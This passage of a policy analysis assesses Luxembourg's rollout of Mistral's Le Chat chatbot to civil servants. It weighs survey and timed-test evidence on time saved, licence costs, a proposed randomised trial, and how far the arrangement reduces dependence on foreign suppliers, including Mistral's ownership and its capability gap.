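The sample was also unusual in that managers made up 35% of respondents and only 20% of testers were beginners with generative AI. Of those beginners, 43% used the assistant for just one kind of task. A general release reaches many more beginners, so satisfaction in Luxembourg will probably be lower than in the French trial, at least at first.

The number of replies from the finance ministries kept falling after March, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that half of respondents used the assistant at least once a week. If half of the 465 people who replied in June did so, that is about 233 people, or 17% of the 1,359 who answered in December. The real share was probably much higher, since busy people skip questionnaires about tools they like, but only usage records could show how much higher.

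Another 41% reportedly used the assistant "at least once a month". This figure must exclude the weekly users, who alone made up 50% of respondents. The two groups total 91%, which is very high for a new office tool. This is another sign that people who had stopped using the assistant also stopped answering the survey.

Other French surveys have also drawn mostly AI users. The Assemblée nationale (2026) sent a questionnaire on AI to 2,600 deputies and their staff, and 85.4% of respondents reported using AI tools. The share was 89% in the French government's survey of public employees in April 2026, but the two figures are not directly comparable because deputies' assistants have more freedom to choose their tools than tax officials do. The Assemblée reports a response rate of 20%, based on 518 replies, but only 425 were usable, which lowers the rate to 16%. Neither survey provides much information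 about colleagues who avoid AI.

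## What timed tests show about work saved

Volunteers who used the French state's assistant wrote a summary about five minutes faster and an email about two and a half minutes faster. In larger studies elsewhere, the results ranged from no time saved on data analysis to a third less time spent answering questions about a long document. Luxembourg does not seem to have published a timed test of Le Chat, so any estimate of the time it saves has to rely on tests from other countries.

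Many of the available figures are users' own estimates, which can differ a lot from measured time because users have to guess how long a task would have taken without the assistant. They may also forget time spent rewording requests, or overstate the savings because they want to keep their licence.

Some reported savings come from work that nobody needed. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), British officials kept diaries of how they used Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of two hours per data analysis task. The average fell to 0.6 hours when the department counted time as lost if staff didn't use the result or did the task only because they had Copilot.

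A comparison group does the same work without the assistant, so researchers can measure the difference instead of guessing it. The comparison is most reliable when researchers assign access at random, since volunteers tend to be keener on AI and may work differently anyway. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of randomised trial. Laboratory experiments isolate the tool's effect on a set task, while field experiments capture how people behave in their actual jobs. An assistant could do very well in a laboratory experiment but make little difference in a field experiment if people rarely have a suitable task or forget to use it.

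### The French timed tasks

The DITP, the French reform office, ran focus groups in which about 30 volunteers each did one task with the assistant and one without. The tasks were to summarise a six-page document in a short note and to answer a chain of emails. Two independent markers graded the results out of 20 using criteria set in advance.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mean saving | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
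|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | 21 min | 19 min | 2.5 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 5.4 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The assistant cut the time by about 12% for emails and 16% for summaries, while marks rose by 0.95 points for emails and 1.28 for summaries. The higher marks are encouraging because people can easily finish faster by doing worse work. The savings do not exactly match the times, presumably because of rounding.

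The test was too small to establish how large the savings are. Nobody did the same task both ways, so each comparison is between two groups of perhaps 16 people. If individual times typically varied by ten minutes around the average, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about seven minutes between the groups. Both groups also appear to have started with the task they did without AI, so some of the improvement could come from people getting used to the test, or tiredness could have hidden part of AI's benefit.

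The DITP warns that the results cannot under any circumstances be generalised to all state employees, because there was little data, the participants were volunteers and the setting only partly resembled real working conditions.

The office also asked participants what difference they thought the assistant would have made. Of those who wrote the summary, 89% thought the assistant would have saved them time, compared with 73% of those who wrote the email. These high shares are compatible with the modest time savings measured, because a person who expects to save five minutes also answers yes. Only 40% thought the assistant would have improved their email, although emails written with it got higher marks.

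### Larger studies of office assistants

Most of the British evidence comes from one large trial of Copilot in late 2024, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Twelve public bodies took part, and two of them, the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), also published their own evaluations. DWP's evaluation (2026) added a comparison group.

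Two randomised trials provide stronger evidence. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested staff at the Central Bank of Ireland on set tasks. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed employees of 66 large firms for six months as they did their normal work.

| Study | People | Comparison | Measure of time | Main result |
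|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 replies; 20,000 licences | None | Self-report | 26 minutes saved a day |
| DWP | 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users, not random | Self-report | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | 300 licence holders | None | Self-report | 1.3 hours saved per drafted document; 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
| Department for Business and Trade, observed tasks | 6 users | 5 non-users, not random | Timed by an observer | Summaries: 13 minutes instead of 42; data analysis: 25 instead of 21 |
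| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 143 staff | Random | Recorded by participants | Document questions: 33 minutes instead of 50; data analysis: no significant difference |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 workers | Random | Software logs | 1.3 hours less email a week; no significant change in meeting time |

The figure of 26 minutes saved a day is the weakest of these, although the trial was large. Users chose a time band, such as "more than an hour", and the Government Digital Service converted the bands into minutes. Only about 36% of licence holders replied, and there was no comparison group. The Service suggests reading the figure alongside other research on what such savings are worth.

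DWP's comparison with non-users is an improvement, but staff got their licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimated saving from about 11 minutes to 19. The analysts argue that enthusiasts spend longer on some tasks anyway, which would hide part of the benefit. That may be true, but an estimate that depends so heavily on one adjustment is fragile, especially since staff rated their initial interest after months of using Copilot.

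The 19 minutes also seem to be an average across eight tasks, not a daily total. The savings for the separate tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155 minutes. Few people can have saved that much in a day, and only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour. The survey answers are probably a poor measure of time saved, even if they correctly show that users felt faster.

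Of the three, only the Department for Business and Trade checked its self-reports with timed tests. Staff reported saving time on data analysis, but the Copilot users it observed were slower than non-users and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 2.7. Copilot users made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while non-users scored 5. For emails, staff diaries showed a saving of about 12 minutes, but the observed difference was 13 seconds. Copilot users wrote summaries 29 minutes faster and more accurately. The department observed only 11 people, so any of these differences could reflect individual skill, and it treats them as supplementary evidence.

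The UK tax authority reportedly found smaller time savings after distributing 3,000 Copilot licences at random. After adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who replied, it estimated that participants saved 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. That is about 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure, and it is still self-reported.

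The Irish trial is the most relevant to Luxembourg's office staff, because public employees had to find information in a long document and explain it. The group with AI was 34% faster, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored that group's answers 17% higher. People who had done badly on an earlier test gained the most. Participants recorded their own times, but noting the time during a task is much more reliable than estimating a typical day's saving.

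However, the AI group did worse on questions that required information from several parts of the document. Civil servants' files often spread information this way, with a date in one letter and the exception in another. On the data task, the AI group scored 32.3 out of 40, while the group without AI scored 36.5. Fitzpatrick and colleagues therefore found that AI helped greatly with some tasks and clearly worsened results on others in the same organisation, so an average saving for "office work" would depend mostly on the mix of tasks.

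Dillon and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when workers can choose whether to use Copilot. Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a Copilot licence cut this by 1.3 hours on average, while using Copilot in at least half of the weeks cut it by 3.6 hours. The 1.3-hour figure is the better guide for a government that gives everyone access, because it includes people who hardly use the tool. The typical licence holder used Copilot in only 39% of weeks.

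The software logs do not measure the quality of the emails. Microsoft also ran this trial of its own product, although random assignment and automatic measurement left less room for bias than a survey would. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reported that users completed documents 12% faster. The later analysis covered more workers and firms and found a smaller overall effect on documents that was not statistically significant.

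### How much the age of the models matters

Apart from the French test, these studies used AI systems from 2023 to early 2025. The Irish participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, particularly at calculation, programming and working with long documents. The poor results for data analysis are probably out of date, since a current model can write and run a program to analyse a spreadsheet instead of predicting the answer as text.

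Savings on summaries may have grown less. The French test was the most recent, but its saving of 16% was about half that of the Irish test. The tasks and models differed, so this does not show that newer models help less, but it does suggest that the model's ability was not the main limit. A model can write a summary in under a minute, yet the French volunteers needed 28 minutes. They must have spent most of that time reading, wording requests and editing. A better model reduces editing, but an official who has to know the document still has to read it.

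The results are even less useful for judging agents. An agent could save much more time than a chatbot, but the saving would depend heavily on how much of its work someone has to check.

### How many summaries would pay for a licence

Putting a price on officials' time helps show whether savings of a few minutes could justify the cost. If an hour of an official's time costs the state €60, or €1 a minute, a summary that saves 5.4 minutes is worth €5.40. The €60 is a round number for illustration, not an official figure.

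If the reported payments to Mistral covered 50,000 people, each licence would cost €160 a year, and an official would need to write 30 summaries a year, or fewer than three a month, to cover that cost. If the payments covered only the 700 users reported at the launch, each licence would cost €11,400 a year, and an official would need to write about 2,110 summaries, or ten every working day, which hardly anyone does. The middle row below uses the 14,000 people who had access by summer 2026.

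| Annual cost per user | Summaries needed | Summaries needed with 3 extra minutes of checking |
|---:|---:|---:|
| €160 | 30 | 67 |
| €570 | 106 | 238 |
| €11,400 | about 2,110 | 4,750 |

In the last column, the saving falls to 2.4 minutes. The French times presumably include whatever checking the volunteers did, but an official who is responsible for the result might check more carefully than a volunteer in a focus group. At two minutes a page, rereading the whole six-page document would take 12 minutes. The saving would then become a loss of 6.6 minutes, and no number of summaries would recover the cost of the licence.

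The result is less sensitive to the labour cost. Without extra checking, the €160 licence would pay for itself after 45 summaries at €40 an hour instead of €60, and after 23 at €80. If each summary saved 29 minutes, as in the British timed test, six would be enough at €60 an hour. The chatbot is therefore likely to pay for itself for people who write a lot, if checking takes little time. For someone who needs one summary a month, it would have to help with other work too.

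The calculation leaves out the cost of the state's own servers and staff, which would raise the number of summaries needed. It also leaves out the value of better writing, although an extra point out of 20 could matter more than five minutes if the note is for a minister. The €5.40 is the value of an official's time and does not return to the budget, because the state pays the same salary whether the summary takes 28 minutes or 33.

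### Why citizens may not notice

Time saved at a desk does not automatically give a citizen a faster decision, since some of it goes into checking. A few of the users DWP interviewed felt they had to verify everything by hand, and one thought it would have been better to do the task manually from the start.

Most of the remaining time seems to go into other work. In the same evaluation, 89% of users who answered the question said they used the time for other tasks, and about 60% used it to improve their work or to plan. These can be good uses of public money. A policy official may finally get to an important project and produce something valuable, but a person waiting for a housing grant will not benefit.

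The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. Productivity was not the main aim of that part of the evaluation, so the department had collected little data on it and could have missed an effect.

Surveys show a similar gap. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries. Of those who used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. Managers who do not know about the saved time can hardly plan to use it for more cases. But if they raise targets too quickly, staff may check less.

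The Microsoft trial has more direct evidence on waiting times. Regular Copilot users spent much less time on email, but they answered about as many conversations as before and did not reply significantly faster. The people they wrote to therefore gained little, although the users had more uninterrupted time for other work.

The delay may also be somewhere else in the process. Suppose a grant application takes 40 days, but officials work on it for only two hours. The rest of the time, it waits for a missing payslip, another office's opinion or a signature. Saving five minutes of those two hours would make no visible difference. A tool that spotted the missing payslip on the first day could save weeks, even if it saved the official no time.

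Small time savings matter when a lack of staff time causes the delay. If a unit receives 100 applications a week but can handle only 95, its backlog grows by five every week. Cutting the work on each application by 6% would raise its capacity to 101, and the backlog would stop growing. The same tool could have no effect on delays in an office where they have other causes.

### A test for Luxembourg

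Luxembourg has already given Le Chat to most of its office staff, so it can no longer easily compare them with similar colleagues who have no access. It still has a good opportunity to make such a comparison in the next step, when it builds AI into the handling of incoming documents. The state will probably introduce this gradually anyway. If it drew lots to decide which units went first, the units still waiting would form a comparison group, and every unit would eventually get the tool.

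For example, the state could choose 24 units that handle applications and record their processing times for three months. Six randomly chosen units would then start using the AI tool, and six more would follow every two months. In the sixth month, 12 units would have it and 12 would not. A holiday period or a sudden rise in applications would affect both groups, so analysts would not mistake it for an effect of the tool. The state should randomly select whole units rather than individual officials, because colleagues in a unit share files and a faster official can shorten the queue for everyone.

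The main measure should be the number of days between an application's arrival and the decision. MyGuichet and the administrations' own systems probably already record both dates for many procedures. Analysts should separate the days spent waiting for the applicant from the days spent waiting inside the administration. They should also measure the working time per case in a sample. Specialists should recheck some of the files without knowing which units used AI, because a unit that had stopped noticing mistakes could look faster.

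The state can do all of this without monitoring individual officials. It could publish results by unit, which would respect the civil service chamber's objection to measuring keystrokes. It should also announce the main measure before the test starts, so nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards. Fitzpatrick and colleagues registered their experiment in advance for a similar reason.

Luxembourg is so small that few units do the same work, which makes them hard to compare. Comparing each unit with its own earlier results would help, but the test might still miss a small effect. The government could therefore add a timed test of Le Chat. If 200 officials each summarised two files of similar difficulty, one with the chatbot and one without, in random order, the estimate of the average time saved would probably be accurate to within about two minutes. That assumes the saving typically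 varies by about 12 minutes from person to person. The files should include German and Luxembourgish as well as French, and timing should continue until the official is willing to sign the summary.

Together, the two tests would show whether saving time on summaries also shortens applications. If officials finish summaries faster but applications take as long as before, the government should check whether missing documents, approvals or other offices are causing the delay. If applications also take less time and the specialists find no more mistakes than before, citizens are getting a better service.

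## Whether the arrangement reduces dependence on foreign suppliers

Luxembourg's arrangement protects the state well against suddenly losing its staff chatbot, because the model runs on the state's own machines. It does much less to reduce long-term dependence on foreign suppliers, since new versions of the model come from one French company and the chips that run it almost certainly come from outside Europe.

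The government wants to keep its own services running whatever a supplier does, and to help Europe buy less technology from the United States. A purchase can serve one of these aims without serving the other.

### The government's case

If the state had rented an assistant from an American cloud company instead, American authorities could order the company to hand over the data under the US CLOUD Act, even if it was stored in Europe. The company could also end the service suddenly, by choice or because of sanctions.

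Requests to Le Chat stay at the CTIE as long as web search is off, and Mistral cannot stop the chatbot by closing an account. CDO Magazine quotes Mensch as saying that Mistral's models "give governments the keys". He also told the French deputies that losing access to AI was not a theoretical risk, according to the Assemblée nationale.

Mensch also argues that a continent that imports everything has no leverage over its suppliers, and that its payments fund research elsewhere. Europe imports nearly 80% of its digital infrastructure and technology, according to testimony to the same inquiry by Stéphanie Schaer, head of the French state's digital directorate (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). Mistral is spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Luxembourg's reported €8 million a year is less than 1% of that, so Luxembourg probably helps the company more as a reference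 customer than as a source of income.

The argument about a cut-off is convincing, but it depends more on where the model runs than on who made it. Techzine notes that Google can offer the same kinds of control that Mistral advertises, since its Gemma model is downloadable. If the CTIE ran Gemma on its own machines, the requests would stay in Luxembourg too. A European supplier mainly reduces the risk that a foreign government interferes with support, updates or future licences.

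### What ministers mean by sovereignty

On 6 June 2025, members of parliament Ben Polidori, Liz Braz and Francine Closener asked how the government would define and measure digital sovereignty by 2030 and which indicators it would use (question number 2423).

Margue, Obertin and Delles replied on 8 July, three weeks after the government signed with Mistral. They defined digital sovereignty as a state's capacity to exercise autonomous, secure and strategic control over its digital technologies. They named no indicators and did not mention Mistral. They wrote that sovereignty would take shape as the government carried out the actions and flagship projects in its three strategies for data, AI and quantum technologies.

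The sovereignty goal is very easy to meet, because the government could complete every project and count that as sovereignty even if all the projects relied on the same supplier. Delles (2026) used the word just as loosely when he listed the new MeluXina-AI supercomputer as sovereign infrastructure. Having the machine in Luxembourg is useful, but it does not change who makes the processors.

The French definition, which the prime minister's office issued in February 2026, is easier to apply. It covers dependence on non-European suppliers for infrastructure, software, services, hosting and hardware. Schaer said that in practice her directorate looks for protection from foreign laws that reach across borders and the ability to replace any component. Being able to replace components also protects the state if a supplier goes bankrupt.

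Luxembourg could easily track its dependence on foreign suppliers. For each important system, the government would estimate how many months and how much money it would need to replace the supplier, then publish whether those figures were rising or falling.

### Who controls each layer

The table addresses whether Le Chat could be replaced. The entries on licences and prices are partly inferences because the contract is not public.

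| Layer | Who controls it | If the supplier withdrew | If the supplier changed owners | If prices rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CTIE | Files stay in place; web search might stop | New owner gets no automatic access | Little effect |
| Data centre | CTIE | Service continues if the CTIE has the skills | Little effect | Higher running costs |
| Chips | Almost certainly non-European makers | Installed chips keep working; expansion stalls | Little immediate effect | Growth costs more |
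| Model | Mistral owns it; CTIE runs a copy | Copy still works; right to use it depends on the licence | Existing contract probably continues | Probably no effect until renewal |
| Updates and support | Mistral | Model ages; some faults stay unrepaired | New owner sets priorities | State pays more, switches or goes without |
| Ownership of Mistral | Its shareholders | One investor's exit changes little | Luxembourg cannot block a sale | State's shares gain very little |

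The state's control over the data centre depends on the skills of its staff. A speaker at another hearing of the French inquiry, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, called a data centre without documentation and operating skills an empty shell. The CTIE had 50 new posts vacant in June 2026, though these may have little to do with AI. The state could test its control by running Le Chat for a month without help from Mistral, including at least one planned breakdown.

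A cutoff in chip supplies would take longer to cause problems, because processors keep working after their manufacturer stops selling to a country. Eventually, though, the state would be unable to replace broken ones or serve more users. In January 2025, the US government announced limits on how many advanced AI chips Luxembourg and most other countries could buy. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

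Choosing Mistral does not solve this, because Mistral needs the same chips to train its next models. Schaer's directorate lists graphics cards, the usual processors for AI, among the dependencies that France still has to map. Mensch also described shortages of memory, circuit boards and hard disks, so a small customer could struggle to buy equipment even without a political dispute.

The state depends on Mistral most heavily for updates and support. An old model can still summarise a letter, but attackers may find new flaws in the software around it. Only Mistral can fix flaws in the parts whose code it keeps private. Mistral also knows best how to adjust the system when the state adds new uses.

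Prices could rise too. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Mensch whether AI companies might raise prices sharply once customers had reorganised their work around the technology. He answered that companies invest heavily at first because they know they can raise prices and margins after capturing the market. He was mainly worried about American companies, but a French company has the same incentive when a customer can't easily switch.

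Mistral says its customers are not locked into one company's prices or plans, according to Techzine. That is fairly plausible for a chatbot, because a civil servant can type the same question into another one. The claim is less plausible once administrations build agents and connect the model to their specialised programs, since they would have to adapt and retest each connection after a switch. Luxembourg has planned this work for the next phase, so it should negotiate its exit terms before then.

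### Whether the state could keep its installed models

Technically, the arrangement almost certainly reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, because the CTIE's copy of the model does not need Mistral's computers to produce text. The main exception would be if the software regularly checks for a valid licence key and stops without one. It is unclear whether Le Chat does this.

Legally, the licence determines whether the arrangement reduces Luxembourg's dependence on foreign suppliers. Mistral sells access to proprietary models and also publishes open-source ones, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). An open-source licence would normally let the state use a model indefinitely, but a commercial licence might end with the contract, and the state might then have to delete the model.

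Luxembourg reportedly pays for licences, and France's 2025 agreement specifies a commercial model, so a commercial licence seems more likely. But neither the government nor Mistral appears to have published the terms, and the state could have negotiated a permanent right to use the version it has.

Even if that right ended, the state would have alternatives. Euronews reported that organisations can run Mistral Large 4, released for download in October 2026, on their own servers. The CTIE could install that or another company's downloadable model if its hardware was powerful enough. It would have to check the model's licence first, because Mistral has limited some earlier downloadable models to research use. It would also need a new chat program if it lost the right to use Le Chat. The service could continue, though it would probably be worse for some months.

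A permanent licence would be most valuable when the contract comes up for renewal. If Mistral asked for €12 million a year instead of €8 million, the state could refuse and keep using the old version for a year while it invited competing bids. Without the licence, it would have to pay or quickly move more than 14,000 users.

### Who owns Mistral

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in the five funding rounds that Orrick lists, more than half of it in September 2026. After the previous round, in September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, was the largest shareholder with about 11%, according to Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) also lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the American chip maker Nvidia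 as shareholders at that point.

South Korea's Samsung, the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund led Mistral's September 2026 funding round, Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. The European Commission set up the Scaleup fund so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. The new investors also included funds managed by the American company BlackRock. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) asked how far Mistral still controls its own capital, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors.

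Paperjam reported Mensch as saying in May 2026 that American investors held less than 30% of Mistral. According to the official record, he gave that figure for venture capital firms, while explaining that part of the profits would go to the United States. The figure may therefore exclude other American shareholders, such as Nvidia.

The figure also predates the latest funding round. If all €3 billion went into new shares at a valuation of €21 billion, those shares would make up about 14% of the company. An American holding of 30% would fall to about 26% if American investors bought none of the new shares, but rise to about 33% if they bought half. The actual split is not public. These percentages also don't show who controls the company, since some shares may carry more votes than others.

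Mensch told the deputies that Mistral turns down offers to buy it and eventually wants to list on a stock exchange. These are statements of intent, and a listing would make it easier for outsiders to build up a stake. According to the Assemblée nationale, after reports that Apple was interested in Mistral, a French member of parliament asked the government how it would prevent a foreign takeover. France can block some foreign purchases of sensitive companies, but Luxembourg has no such power over a company based in Paris.

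Close ties to a company do not guarantee advance warning of its partnerships. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). That same month, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. A finance ministry official said France had not known about the partnership beforehand, according to Reuters' *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024).

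### Luxembourg's €10 million

Luxembourg's finance ministry announced the state's investment on Facebook on 8 September 2026. It wanted to contribute to greater technological sovereignty, according to Tageblatt.

The state probably owns the shares directly. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) and StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier*, an edited version of Mistral's press release, both list the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as a new investor. Neither names a public bank or fund. Finance minister Roth (2025) told parliament that the State Treasury keeps a register of the state's shareholdings, so an updated entry could confirm who holds the shares.

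Tageblatt's report does not mention the type of shares, any voting rights or how long the state must keep the shares. At a valuation of €21 billion, €10 million buys about 0.05% of Mistral, far too little to influence a sale or a price rise.

The state is now both a customer and a shareholder of Mistral, which could make it less willing to criticise or replace the company. But its financial incentive to favour Mistral is tiny. Even if overpaying by €1 million raised Mistral's value by €10 million, the state's shares would gain less than €5,000.

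A more serious concern is that a government that has praised a company, bought its product and invested in it may hesitate to publish a bad test result or choose a competitor, because doing so would be politically embarrassing. The government does not seem to have addressed this concern in public. It could address it by opening the next contract to competition and asking people outside the ministries involved to judge the bids. If the five-year term is correct and began with the signing, the next contract would be due in 2030.

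### What the choice costs in capability

In late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable ones are Chinese. A state that insists on a European supplier therefore has to accept a weaker model for now.

Mistral also has far less money to catch up. OpenAI's latest valuation was about $852 billion, according to Tageblatt, roughly 35 times Mistral's $24 billion. Mensch said Mistral aimed to have one gigawatt of computing power by 2029 and admitted that this would not be enough. Many of its current sites have about 40 megawatts each, 4% of that target.

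Mensch disputes that the gap is large in every area. He called Mistral one of the leaders in open models and told the deputies that its models could find every software flaw publicly credited to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking capabilities. But he sells a competing product, and finding a flaw that someone has already announced is easier than finding it first.

The size of the gap also depends on which model Luxembourg uses. Euronews reported that Mistral says Large 4 has advanced coding and cyber-defence capabilities, but Le Chat at the CTIE could be running an older or smaller model. Comparing Large 4 with the best American model might therefore understate how far Luxembourg's chatbot lags behind.

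A better model would probably make little difference for short summaries, because reading and editing take most of the time. Translation between French, German and English is similar, although a specialist still needs to check legal terms.

Sorting documents is also a fairly easy task, but small differences in accuracy matter when there are many documents. If the state receives 1,000 documents a day, a model that sorts 98% correctly makes 20 mistakes a day, twice as many as one that sorts 99% correctly. The state could compensate with a few more checks.

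The gap matters much more for agents, because each step depends on the previous ones. To take invented rates as an example, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time completes about 90% of its tasks without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes about 74%. A model that is good enough for a chatbot may therefore be too weak for an agent. Programming has the same problem, so the CTIE's developers may notice the gap more than the officials who write notes.

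A weaker tool can also undermine the sovereignty argument if officials use American chatbots instead. Most of the French testers thought other AI tools met their needs better.

General rankings of AI models are a poor guide to how well they handle Luxembourgish, since most of the tests are in English or a few other widely spoken languages. Luxembourgish is close to German, so a model may understand a Luxembourgish letter well but answer with German words and spellings. The Guichet.lu chatbot replies in French to questions in Luxembourgish, possibly because it too understands Luxembourgish better than it writes it.

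Mensch sees Europe's many languages as an advantage for AI, and said Mistral needs skilled people who speak several of them to help train its models. He did not mention Luxembourgish. Neither the government's launch statement nor its page on Le Chat gives test results for Luxembourgish. The LLM4Gov study that the state commissioned in 2024 was supposed to cover the language, so its results would be a good starting point.

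The state could test this directly and inexpensively by writing 200 realistic letters in Luxembourgish with invented names, then asking Le Chat, a leading American model and a Chinese downloadable model to summarise and answer each one. Native speakers would grade the results without knowing which model wrote them. Because the letters would contain no real data, the state could safely send them to foreign services. The results would show how much quality, if any, Luxembourg gives up by choosing Mistral for work in Luxembourgish, a language in which no large company has much reason to invest.

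### France's assistant and the Franco-German plan

France and Germany have similar aims but divide the work between suppliers differently.

| Project | Host | AI supplier | How easily the state could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat in Luxembourg | CTIE | Mistral | Easy for simple chats, harder for agents; licence terms unpublished |
| Assistant IA in France | Probably Outscale | Probably Mistral | Host and model come from separate companies |
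| Franco-German plan | Not named in the announcement | Mistral and SAP | Open to other European suppliers, but the software is hard to replace |

France began offering its assistant to about a million state employees on 16 June 2026, according to Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the prime minister described what the tool should do when he announced the funding, but did not name a supplier. Two months earlier, Schaer had told the deputies that the state was building its shared AI systems with Mistral and Outscale, a French cloud company that provides the computing power. The assistant probably runs on those systems.

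France therefore has to trust a private company with its hosting, which Luxembourg avoids. But Schaer said seven companies had the French state's security certification for cloud services, so France can choose other hosts. French civil servants know their tool as Assistant IA, whatever model it uses. Luxembourg's staff use a product called Le Chat and take courses on Mistral, so they would notice a change of supplier much more.

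Luxembourg already takes a less dependent approach to instant messaging. Schaer said the state's service uses the same open-source software as Tchap, the French service, which has more than 400,000 regular users. The state can modify such software or hire another company to maintain it. Luxembourg is also a founding member of a European consortium that develops shared digital tools for governments. Luxembourg could likewise use an open-source chat program, connecting it to Mistral's model now and switching to another later.

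The Franco-German plan extends further into the administration's work. In 2025, the two governments announced that they intended to work with Mistral and SAP, a German company that makes software for finance, purchasing and personnel. *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), from Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), describes tools that would classify invoices, help with audits, draft texts for civil servants and check whether citizens are eligible for services. A binding agreement was due by mid-2026, and the first uses were to follow between 2026 and 2030.

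The governments want to keep the partnership open to other European suppliers, but adding a supplier is much easier than removing one. An administration can change its chatbot in a few months, while replacing the software that pays its invoices can take years. France and Germany plan to oversee the work through a joint board of ministers, and together they are a far larger customer than Luxembourg. If they get the right to keep their models or move their agents to another supplier, Luxembourg could ask Mistral for the same terms.
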